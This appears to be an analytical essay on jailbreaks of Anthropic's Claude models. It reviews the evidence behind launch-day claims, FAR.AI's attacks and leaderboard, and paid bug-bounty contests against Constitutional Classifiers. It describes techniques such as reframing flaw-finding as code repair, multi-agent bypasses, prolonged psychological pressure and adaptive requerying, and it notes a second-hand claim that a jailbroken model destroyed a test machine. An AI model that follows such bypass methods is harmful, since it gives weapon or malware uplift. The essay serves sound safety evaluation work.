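The biology-only note in Anthropic's announcement would have been convenient to add once the jailbreaks appeared, so another reader checked whether that had happened. The earliest archived copies the reader could find already contained the note. Anthropic could still have edited the announcement in the first hours, but nothing suggests that it did.

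Pliny's success on the first day is therefore evidence about the model's refusal training, not the new classifiers. But someone who took Anthropic's statements about CBRN protections at face value could reasonably consider a chemical jailbreak on launch day a failure.

Zvi raised a more general objection, asking how Anthropic will stop a model from giving the many steps needed for something worse if it can't stop the model from giving the formula of a nerve agent. He suggested possible answers. Each step might be unreliable and risk detection, or each might need its own custom attack. Monitoring might flag a suspicious pattern across a conversation, or the jailbreak might impair the model too much for it to help with hard problems.

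The first of these answers works like the ten-step calculation by Sharma and colleagues. If each question has an independent 10 per cent chance of being detected, someone who asks one question escapes detection 90 per cent of the time, but someone who needs ten answers escapes only about 35 per cent of the time. The protection could therefore fail to stop someone demonstrating a jailbreak on launch day but still hinder someone building a weapon. In practice the effect is weaker, because a method that hides one question will probably hide the next. Zvi doubted that the distinctions were fully real, but guessed that the arrangement would probably work for the time being.

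The first-day reports concern Opus 4. This section has none for Sonnet 4, which was released the same day without Constitutional Classifiers. If the same person had tried the same biological questions on both models, the difference in results would have given some evidence of the classifiers' effect.

### Opus 4.6 and Fable 5

In February 2026 AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, announced that it had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes. CIO Influence published the company's press release as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*. The company claims it obtained detailed instructions for making the nerve agent sarin and the smallpox virus, and "actionable" guidance on anthrax. If that is accurate, it matters more than Pliny's result against Opus 4, because the classifiers exist to block answers about biological weapons such as smallpox and anthrax.

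But it's hard to tell how much of it is accurate. The release doesn't include the questions, the number of attempts or any outside assessment of the answers. "Actionable" is the company's word, and the company sells protection against this kind of attack. It also attributes the jailbreak to a change in the model's training. Opus 4.6 refused 14 per cent of requests related to AI safety research, down from about 60 per cent, and the company says this made a nearly universal jailbreak possible. That might explain why the model answered, but not how detailed text about smallpox got past a separate classifier that checks the output. Perhaps the attack also bypassed the classifier, or the answers were too vague to trigger it.

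According to the announcement, the team succeeded "in just 30 minutes following its release", which could mean the time since launch or the time spent working. The same team had attacked Google's Gemini 3 Pro a few weeks earlier and claimed success in under five minutes, so it may well have already had a method that needed only small changes.

Pliny's next prominent claim concerned Claude Fable 5, the publicly available model in Anthropic's more capable Mythos class. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) dates the launch to 9 June 2026. Pliny said he had bypassed the safeguards by using several AI agents together, and the alleged results concerned cybersecurity and chemistry. He also published what he described as the system prompt, which Anthropic did not confirm as genuine. The security company 0DIN places his post "days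 earlier" than 12 June, which means it appeared within about two days of the launch.

This time Anthropic publicly disputed the claim, saying that the demonstration did not bypass the model's safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026). Both sides could be right, because Pliny may have got the model to produce text that its refusal training should have prevented but that fell outside the categories the classifiers block.

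Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block malware development and exploit writing, and to allow log analysis, the repair of known flaws and discussion of widely taught security practice. A screenshot labelled "cyber" could show any of these. Anthropic also says that it doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and that it publishes these prompts itself, so the leak proves nothing about the safeguards even if the text is genuine. Anthropic wrote all this after the dispute, alongside a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, and it has an obvious interest in defining jailbreaks narrowly. An outsider would need the full conversation to settle the matter.

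A separate finding by Amazon probably led the US government to restrict exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after which Anthropic disabled both models on 12 June. Techzine reports that Amazon got past a refusal by presenting a search for security flaws as a request to repair code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the White House's report on the finding at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she calls the result "the model working as intended" for defence. Willison's later post adds that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Techzine considers the jailbreak minor at most, since less capable models could find the same flaws. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) attributes the restriction to Pliny's post instead, but Moussouris had read the government's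 report, and her account fits Amazon's finding. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in July, after about three weeks.

### The claims side by side

In the table, "gap" means that no dated, attributable evidence settles the point. It doesn't mean that nothing happened.

| Model and release | Claimant | Time after release | Content | Reproduced? | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
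| Claude 3, March 2024 | Pliny | Gap (known only from an interview at least two months later) | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | Pliny | Nine days at most | Help with hacking | Informally, by Thacker | Gap |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 22 October 2024 | Pliny, second-hand | Gap | Destruction of a test machine, second-hand | Gap | Gap |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
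| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Pliny, according to Zvi | Same day | Chemical weapons | Gap | Outside the classifiers' scope, according to an apparent employee |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AIM Intelligence | 30 minutes, or 30 minutes of work | Chemical and biological weapons | Gap | Gap |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Pliny | About two days at most | Cybersecurity and chemistry | Gap | Disputed that it bypassed the classifiers |

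### How much weight the claims can carry

Nothing in the table suggests that the interval grew after Anthropic introduced classifiers. The earliest usable figure is nine days at most, and the later ones run from half an hour to about two days. I would not conclude that the models became easier to break, because the earliest interval may have been shorter than nine days and the later claims mostly concern material that the model's classifiers did not clearly cover.

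The time from release to the first claim also depends on how many people are trying. Suppose an attacker working alone would need 100 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. If 100 such people start at release, the first success comes after about one hour. If the next model would take each person 200 hours on average but 400 people try, the first success comes after about half an hour, even though the model is harder to break. Real attackers differ in skill and copy one another, but a larger crowd will still tend to shorten the time to the first claim.

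Attackers can start with jailbreaks that already exist. 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model as soon as it comes out, and it says that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on the first day without any new research. The company sells a scanning product, so it benefits from alarming results.

A screenshot of a successful jailbreak does not show the failed attempts before it. If a jailbreak works one time in five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, and the screenshot will look the same as one from a jailbreak that works every time. Pliny's remark about needing a few retries suggests that this is a practical concern.

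News coverage can make a claim look better supported than it is, because many articles can repeat the same piece of evidence, such as a single screenshot. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reports that someone bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks "within days". Bruce Schneier is a respected security writer, but his post repeats the claim without testing it.

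People rarely publish failed jailbreak attempts. One exception is a test from October 2025, in which the blogger minimaxir (2025) simply instructed several models to ignore all guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write erotica and explained why at some length, and the OpenAI and Google models he tested also refused. The request was mild and the attack crude, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a determined attacker. Without many more records of failed attempts, nobody can work out from public posts what share of attempts succeed.

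Reports of how many hours a jailbreak took are almost as scarce. Techzine's *Anthropic Claude hacked LLM becomes malware factory in eight hours*, from January 2026, is an exception. It describes how a man named Zwaan used sustained psychological pressure to get malware out of Claude in a 19,000-word conversation that took about eight hours. Techzine saw parts of the conversation and found they supported his account. The eight hours measure one person's effort on one task, so they can't be compared with the intervals in the table.

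## Independent tests of Claude Opus 4 after its release

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested Claude Opus 4 soon after its release and obtained material on making a chemical weapon in six hours. Most people who post jailbreaks don't report how long the work took. Another outside tester, working alone, gave both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 the same six requests, which allows a rough comparison because only Opus 4 had classifiers.

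### Six hours with Opus 4

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, said in a statement that Zvi quotes that the team found a simple, repeatable way past the input filter, which flagged none of their later queries. The output filter blocked answers so rarely that they at first thought Opus 4 didn't have one. When it did block an answer, they could usually get around it.

The team got instructions for producing a nerve agent by asking a series of questions. In the passage that Zvi quotes, Gleave doesn't say how many questions or answers there were, or explain the trick. He calls the answers helpful, but the passage includes no one else's assessment, and a chemist might have judged them differently.

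The launch classifiers covered only biological weapons, which changes how one reads Gleave's account of the filters. His team took the output filter's inactivity as a weakness, but for chemistry their first impression was nearly right, because Opus 4 had no classifier meant to stop those answers. It is more surprising that any filter intervened at all. Anthropic wrote in its launch report that the new measures often block single chemical facts unintentionally, so a classifier trained on biological weapons probably also flags some chemical questions that resemble its training examples. Claude's older, simpler filters may also have contributed.

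### Did Anthropic miss a universal jailbreak?

Zvi wrote that Anthropic's classifiers had missed at least one simple "universal jailbreak", referring to FAR.AI's. He was claiming both that the attack was universal and that the classifiers should have stopped it.

FAR.AI's method kept working from one question to the next, so its success was not just luck. Gleave's "usually" is consistent with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, but it doesn't establish one without a fixed list of questions and a score for each answer.

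The second claim is wrong because Anthropic had already excluded chemical weapons from the classifiers' scope. A reader of Zvi found the note limiting the scope in the earliest archived copies of the launch announcement they could find. The note almost certainly predates FAR.AI's test, since FAR.AI could test the model only after its release. Someone writing on behalf of FAR.AI later apologised for the confusion in an online discussion and explained that the team had missed the note when it wrote about the test.

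The main text of Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes classifiers trained on "harmful and harmless CBRN-related prompts and completions" to block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". A reader who skipped the notes would reasonably have expected the classifiers to cover a nerve agent.

Gleave made a smaller mistake in the other direction. He wrote that Anthropic thought Claude 4 could give terrorists significant uplift, whereas Anthropic had said only that it could not rule this out for Opus 4.

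The classifiers' narrow scope means they didn't fail here, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism of Anthropic. Anthropic also said in its launch report that it believed its measures were robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model's CBRN-related capabilities, as the ASL-3 standard requires, and those capabilities include chemical weapons. FAR.AI's team took six hours, a short time for a persistent attacker, and did not have to defeat a classifier built for chemical weapons.

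Anthropic could argue that ASL-3 concerns long, end-to-end projects in which the model adds to what people could already do without it, and that the answers FAR.AI obtained may have added little to published chemistry. Somebody qualified would have to compare the answers with what is already available to tell whether this is true. Anthropic could also cite its view that biological weapons account for most of the risk, but that is a better reason to build the biological classifier first than to describe the protections as sufficient for all four kinds of weapon.

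So FAR.AI did find a gap in the protection, but Anthropic had disclosed it, in a place where even professional red-teamers overlooked it.

### FAR.AI's later attack on the biological filters

According to the person who explained the mistake, FAR.AI later found a vulnerability that let it bypass the classifiers on biology, the subject they were meant to cover. The work took about 40 person-hours and produced a general method that could extract information in a range of settings. FAR.AI reported the vulnerability and Anthropic patched it.

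FAR.AI needed about six hours for a subject without a classifier and about 40 for the subject with one, nearly seven times as long. This comparison is probably the most useful result from its work on Claude's safeguards, although it received much less attention than the first. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the six hours may be elapsed time rather than person-hours, the team had more experience by the second attack, and Anthropic may have changed the classifiers in between. But if the ratio is even roughly right, the classifiers made the work considerably harder for skilled attackers, though one person could still do it in a working week.

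The confusion over scope affected estimates of how hard jailbreaking was. One participant in the discussion had estimated that jailbreaking any model took roughly ten hours, which he considered trivial compared with building a biological weapon. He had treated FAR.AI's chemical result as an example of getting past the biological classifiers. When others pointed out the difference between the chemical result and a biological one, he conceded that he might be wrong.

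His estimate was for getting an answer to one particular question, which is easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Another participant agreed that Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks isn't well justified if a group of attackers can do its own jailbreaking, because it could write a new attack for each question. Two replies to this seem sound. An attacker has to send many failed queries while developing each attack, which gives Anthropic more chances to detect the attacker, though this depends on how closely it watches for failed attempts. And someone who doesn't already know the right answer may collect several wrong ones and be unable to tell them from the right one.

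In research on other systems, FAR.AI also found that several layers of safeguards can withstand conventional attacks but fail against one designed to defeat layered defences.

### Six requests to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

A lone researcher tested one jailbreak on models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, kept the prompts private, and sent the technical details to Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The six harmful requests concerned explosives, anthrax, nuclear material, fraud against older people, a cyberattack on a public utility, and terrorism. Each model received each request ten times, for 60 responses per model, and a language model scored each response from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (very harmful).

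Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4 configurations gave the most harmful answers, except for Sonnet 4 with extended thinking, the mode in which it reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the least susceptible, and their refusals were one sentence long. The more susceptible models more often offered a list of supposedly safer alternatives, some of which were just as dangerous as the original request.

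Opus 4's score excludes the anthrax request because the model returned no response, which the researcher attributes to the Constitutional Classifiers. The other five requests, including the one about nuclear material, produced responses that could be scored, as one would expect if the classifiers covered only biology.

| Request | Claude Opus 4 (biological classifiers) | Claude Sonnet 4 (no Constitutional Classifiers) |
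|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | No response, so left out | Response scored |
| The other five | Responses scored | Responses scored |

This is close to a natural experiment, in which one factor happens to vary while others stay roughly constant. Anthropic trained the two models on the same broad mix of data and released them on the same day, but it protected only Opus 4 with classifiers. The researcher sent both models the same jailbreak. If Opus 4 had returned nothing for all six requests, the cause might have been better refusal training or a faulty connection. It returned nothing only for the one biological request, which points much more specifically to the classifiers.

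Ten failures in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if half of all requests to Opus 4 had failed for technical reasons, the probability of such a run would be about one in a thousand.

Refusal training is also an unlikely explanation. When Claude refuses, it normally writes something, and here nothing came back. When the researcher tried the two halves of the jailbreak separately, half of it was enough to get harmful answers from Opus 4 but not from Sonnet 4, and Opus 4 refused less often overall. Opus 4's training seems to have protected it less against this jailbreak than Sonnet 4's did, so it would be odd if that training alone had made Opus 4 so much more cautious about anthrax.

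The comparison still has several weaknesses. The researcher inferred the classifiers' role from a missing response, without confirmation from Anthropic. A user would see the same result whether an input classifier blocked the prompt or an output classifier stopped the answer. The researcher also did not test a harmless question about anthrax, so it is impossible to know whether the classifiers recognised a dangerous request or reacted to the subject. If they reacted to the subject, they might also have blocked a veterinary student's question.

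Ten samples of one request also tell us only about that request. A blunt question about a famous biological weapon is probably among the easiest for a classifier to catch, and nothing suggests that the researcher adapted the jailbreak to get past one. FAR.AI's 40 hours of work on biology show what can happen when someone adapts a jailbreak in this way.

The researcher warns that the grader may have given a 4 to answers that deserved a 2 or 3, particularly for Opus 4, and that the scores seemed to reflect the severity of the content but not its amount. Sonnet 4 often wrote more harmful content when it complied, yet Opus 4 had a higher average because it complied more often. These faults cast doubt on the ranking of the models and on the claim that the answers were very harmful. They have little effect on the anthrax result, which depends on whether the model answered at all.

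OpenAI ran a larger test of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public developer interface, while Anthropic evaluated OpenAI's models in exchange. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to keep them from interfering with the tests. That is sensible for studying how a model behaves, but it means the results provide little evidence of what an ordinary attacker would have faced.

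### Claude against other developers' models in 2026

By 2026 FAR.AI had moved from hand-made attacks on one model to a standard set of attacks on several. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

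FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components and wrote software to recombine them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with Gleave, this produced about 1,500 attacks. Software chose some combinations at random, and an expert steered others towards techniques that seemed likely to work. FAR.AI then sent several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on about three quarters or more of the questions in one of these domains.

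An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, served the attacker's actual goal and covered points on a rubric. Older studies often checked only whether the model began by agreeing. That no longer works well, because some newer models agree and then give harmless information. When asked about explosives, for example, they may list licensed pyrotechnicians.

| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
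|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |

FAR.AI can put a lower limit on the cost of jailbreaking Claude without having found a jailbreak, because a long run of failures suggests that jailbreaks are rare. If one in 500 attacks were a universal jailbreak, an attacker who tried 1,500 at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. So if all 1,500 fail, universal jailbreaks are probably rarer than one in 500, and the attacker should expect to pay for at least 500 attempts to find one. FAR.AI's own calculation may differ, and its attacks aren't independent draws because they share components. The dollar figures cover the cost of using the models but not the attacker's time.

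Claude therefore ties for first among the four products tested. Fable 5 withstood both the chemical and the biological attacks, whereas testers had extracted chemical-weapons information from Opus 4 in six hours. This suggests that Anthropic's protection against chemical misuse improved considerably in 14 months. It doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, because FAR.AI tested each product as a whole, and Fable 5 is a different model with different training.

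0DIN's report that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on release day doesn't necessarily contradict this. A single forbidden answer may count as a success in a catalogue like 0DIN's, whereas FAR.AI's standard requires detailed answers to most of the questions in a dangerous domain.

Gemini and Grok resisted biological attacks fairly well but did much worse on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, which suggests that Anthropic was not alone in starting with biology. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the whole industry did so, partly because its voluntary commitments focused on biology first, and that a safeguard needs about a year of refinement before it is ready for customers. He also thinks chemistry is harder to police. International conventions already name the chemical agents, so the sensitive knowledge is how to make them, and much of that knowledge has legitimate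 uses. These reasons help explain why Anthropic's safeguards had a narrow scope in May 2025, but not why Anthropic mentioned this limit only in a note.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees a refusal, changes something and tries again, from its leaderboard. Its own team had beaten Opus 4 this way in 2025 by adjusting its questions when the output filter intervened. Most serious attackers would do the same. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it describes the leaderboard as a minimum standard that any released model should meet. A high place on it rules out easy, ready-made universal jailbreaks but does not measure how Claude would fare against a patient specialist.

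Combinations steered by an expert produced more universal jailbreaks than random ones, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an increase of about tenfold for some models. The low prices for Grok and Gemini therefore probably overestimate what someone who knows what to try would spend.

The focus on universal jailbreaks leaves out attacks tailored to a single question, which Gleave thinks people may underrate. The leaderboard also includes only one Claude model. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user could try an older or smaller Claude, just as a user in May 2025 could switch from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.

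Resistance to attack can also make a model less useful to ordinary users, which the ranking doesn't measure. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system classed this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable Opus model. Such a wide safety margin is tolerable in biology, where few customers ask anything close to dangerous. Gleave doubts it could work for cybersecurity, because malicious software can closely resemble the legitimate code that paying customers want.

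The first version omits open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An attacker can retrain such a model or run it without any outside classifier. Gleave said that FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave that estimate in conversation and did not base it on a measurement, but he had spent most of a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage. He now thinks that defenders can have it, at least when an attacker needs detailed help over many turns of a conversation.

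## Paid contests to break the classifiers

FAR.AI's figure of 40 hours on the biological filters comes from one team. In a paid contest, many people attack the same system with the same questions, and the organiser logs failures as well as successes. Anthropic has run such contests since 2024, mostly as invitation-only bug bounties. Most of the figures for how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak come from these contests. Anthropic also wrote the rules, graded the answers and chose what to publish.

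### The first bounty

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions an existing bounty on its public models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the novelty when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

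Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They counted 183 as active, meaning that each had sent at least 15 queries and had been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They knew how the system worked and could use any technique. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and payment rose with the number of passes. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

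None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no single report answered more than five questions, and no person's combined reports answered more than six.

The participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype, so this was a serious test. But the prototype had a very high refusal rate, which made blocking jailbreaks much easier than it would be for a filter Anthropic could use in a product.

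Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost innocent, and others elicited very long answers that earned points through their length. The nine reports with more than six passes therefore probably contain less useful material than their scores imply.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, though, that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours, and many participants must have earned nothing. It also paid no more for a full answer than for one with half the detail.

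Their estimate of the hours is also less precise than it looks. The survey it is based on paid $50 per response and cost almost $3,000, so it received fewer than 60 responses.

### The public demo

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic started a week-long contest open to anyone. It again used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with newer classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and blocked far fewer harmless requests. The contest had eight levels, each with one question, and an automated grader decided whether a participant could advance. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

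Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the participant supplied parts of the answer. HackerOne, which ran the contest with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid $55,000 in all. This included the two announced prizes, which went to different winners, and another $25,000 for the two participants who qualified for neither.

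Anthropic had made the newer classifiers much more tolerant of ordinary requests, so it is plausible that they were weaker than the prototype, which nobody had fully broken. The two results are weak evidence for this, though. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours (Anthropic's main figure for the effort in the demo), there would be none in a contest of 4,720 hours about 28 per cent of the time. The questions and the help that participants received also differed between the two contests.

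### How many people tried

Anthropic reported that 339 participants tried to jailbreak the demo, spending about 3,700 hours across more than 300,000 chats. Four completed the full challenge, an average of one for about every 925 hours of collective work.

HackerOne describes the 339 simply as participants. They were in fact only those who passed at least one question. Anthropic explains this in a footnote, which also gives the totals for everyone:

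| | Passed question one | Everyone who tried |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 339 | 13,960 |
| Chats | More than 300,000 | More than 800,000 |
| Hours | About 3,700 | More than 10,000 |
| Share who passed all eight questions | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Collective hours per full pass | About 925 | More than 2,500 |

The success rate is therefore about one in 85 or one in 3,500, depending on who counts as a contestant. Anthropic says it counted only 339 people to see how the system performed against those with jailbreaking experience. The average times mostly support this. The 339 spent about 11 hours each on the demo, whereas the others spent roughly half an hour, so many of the others were probably curious visitors.

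However, Anthropic selected the 339 by their success. A skilled attacker who worked on the first question for two days and failed would not be among them, and the 3,700 hours would not include that person's work. The first bounty's test of activity avoided this problem, because people could meet it without answering any questions. By the same test, the demo probably had between 339 and 13,960 serious attackers.

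The 3,700-hour total is also uncertain. In a post of 9 February quoted by The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, said that somebody had passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. Anthropic gave almost the same totals after the contest had closed, when there were four full passes. Leike may have counted everyone up to the date of his post, while the final figures covered only the 339, or Anthropic may have reused an earlier total. The figure of 925 hours is therefore only approximate, even for the group it describes.

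### What one attacker needs

Three months later, Anthropic estimated that the four successful participants had each worked for at least 33 hours, averaging 50. Together they worked about 200 of the 3,700 hours. Nearly all the rest came from people who passed the first question but never finished.

The collective figure is useful for predicting how soon a crowd of mixed ability will break a system. The 50 hours, little more than a working week, are much more relevant to a single skilled attacker, who can succeed in that time even after other people's attempts have failed for thousands of hours.

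But 50 hours is probably less than a typical skilled attacker would need, because the average includes only those who succeeded within seven days. Somebody who needed 150 hours had no chance to finish. The estimate is also ambiguous because Anthropic does not explain whether it added Ismailov's and Asanova's hours together.

With these reservations, the demo's 50 hours are fairly close to the 40 hours FAR.AI later needed to break the biological classifiers. The two efforts had different targets and standards of success, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

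### Claims of a first-day win

On the day the demo opened, the technology site TestingCatalog posted that it had passed all eight levels. Its article about the contest includes the post but doesn't explain how it passed them (TestingCatalog, 2025). The article also gives the number of questions as ten, the number in the earlier bounty.

The most likely explanation is a bug in the demo's interface. VentureBeat reported the same day that a bug had let people, including Pliny the Liberator, advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. With that bug, a screenshot of the final level would show only that someone had reached it. Nobody has published eight forbidden answers from that day, though there also appears to be no published evidence that TestingCatalog used the bug, knowingly or not.

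Anthropic did not count any of these claims. In its results, it reported that no participant passed all eight levels in the first five days, and it credited Valen Tagliabue, one of the four winners, with the first full pass. It did not mention the bug there. Mentioning it would have helped, because readers who had seen the posts could reasonably have suspected Anthropic of ignoring a defeat.

If VentureBeat's description is right, the decision was fair, because the demo's bug only gave people a higher level number, while the software fault in the first bounty gave them harmful text that the classifier had flagged. Anthropic has since become stricter about the more serious kind of fault, and its ASL-3 report recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

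### How the rules affected the result

Anthropic says the demo was easier to beat than a real product partly because a grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. A person trying to make a weapon could test an answer only by following it, which is slow, difficult and dangerous.

The grader's feedback seems to have helped participants a great deal. According to Anthropic's ASL-3 report, they needed at least 40 rounds of it to pass the sixth question. Even those who had passed seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work to pass the eighth. Without a grader, someone with 40 candidate answers would have to know enough chemistry to recognise the good one, and a person who knew that much would need Claude less.

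Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live product, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers if it found a weakness. Somebody who needed 40 attempts at one question would be easy to notice. How much this protects a real product depends on whether anyone checks for such users, and Anthropic later reduced its offline monitoring.

Other rules probably made the contest harder than a real attack. Participants had only a week and, at first, no prize. They also had to answer exactly the questions Anthropic had chosen, in order, whereas a real attacker could get a difficult step from a textbook or choose a different method. The choice of questions can change the result considerably. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question, and only four contained answers to the hardest. In the demo, two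 participants passed the seventh question but not the eighth, so a contest with seven questions would have had six full passes instead of four.

Anthropic also found errors in the grader, which was a Claude model. The grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that better grading would have changed the outcome for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. At that rate, somebody who submitted 40 answers would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong verdict.

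After an error, people usually ran the grader again and lost a little time. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two participants who had stopped at the last question. Apparently neither moved up, since the number of full passes stayed at four. The errors may have discouraged a few people at the fourth question, but they were too rare to change the overall results.

### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

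On the day the demo opened, Simon Willison said he was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps in their proposed protection".

Anthropic's reason for focusing on universal jailbreaks is that a partial one would leave a non-expert stuck partway through a long project. It also thinks universal jailbreaks were the most obvious danger when it wrote the ASL-3 standard, because almost anyone could then find and use one. On this view, a contest should test whether the classifiers have made universal jailbreaks harder to find and use.

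This is a good reason to give the largest prize for a universal jailbreak, but a weaker reason to treat everything else as a successful defence. Anthropic's own account does not support doing that. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic describes universality as a matter of degree and accepts that a jailbreak gives more uplift when it covers more questions and preserves more of the model's ability.

Two participants in the demo used several jailbreaks to get detailed answers to all eight questions. They had not found a universal jailbreak, but they had the same eight answers as someone who had, and an attacker would care only about the answers. The criterion of universality is awkward in such cases, but it is still useful because a set of separate jailbreaks may fail on a ninth question. If each new answer took three hours, the minimum for the demo's last question, 36 answers would take 108 hours.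 That would deter a casual attacker but perhaps not a committed one.

Willison's objection applies better to the headlines than to the research. The first bounty paid for partial successes, and Sharma and colleagues published the scores for them. The demo offered nothing for passing seven levels, and the summary most people saw was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

The meaning of "universal" has also varied. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions, but their contest required answers to all ten. Cunningham and colleagues, writing about the 2026 redesign of the classifiers, define it as one that works on a majority, though they too apply the label only to jailbreaks that worked on every question. If a majority were enough, the nine reports in the first bounty that answered at least seven of the ten questions could count,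 and the prototype would no longer have a perfect record. There would still be doubts about how those reports earned their scores.

Cunningham and colleagues partly address the objection. Their main measure is the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. This counts serious partial jailbreaks, but it still omits an attack that reliably answers only four questions.

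### Bounties on later models

In May 2025 Anthropic invited people to attack an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the top reward was $25,000 and the programme ran until 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic released Opus 4 and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or public forums, if they concerned biological threats.

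Anthropic did not publish separate results for the May bounty. When it launched Opus 4, the company wrote that the bounty and other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had remedies for all of them.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that red-teamers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in separate input and output classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four were universal jailbreaks, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The paper gives no date for this campaign, but the model and type of classifier match those in the May bounty, so the results probably include it.

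This result was much worse for the classifiers than the demo's single universal jailbreak, but it received far less attention. The attackers may have improved with practice, since Anthropic had invited back people from the first bounty. The 27 hours are also self-reported, whereas Anthropic estimated the demo's figures itself. Even so, experienced people could evidently find a universal jailbreak in less than a working week, shortly before or around the time Anthropic first used such classifiers in a product.

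Red-teamers took longer to find a high-risk vulnerability in the exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. They found two on Opus 4, including a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find.

Anthropic changed the contest before testing the two-stage cascade, which used less compute. It gave participants free access and practice questions with their rubrics, and it replaced four of the eight target questions. The top reward rose to $35,000. Anthropic now paid extra for answers at least three quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's, which gave participants a reason to keep working after an answer had barely passed. It also paid less for jailbreaks that answered only a few questions.

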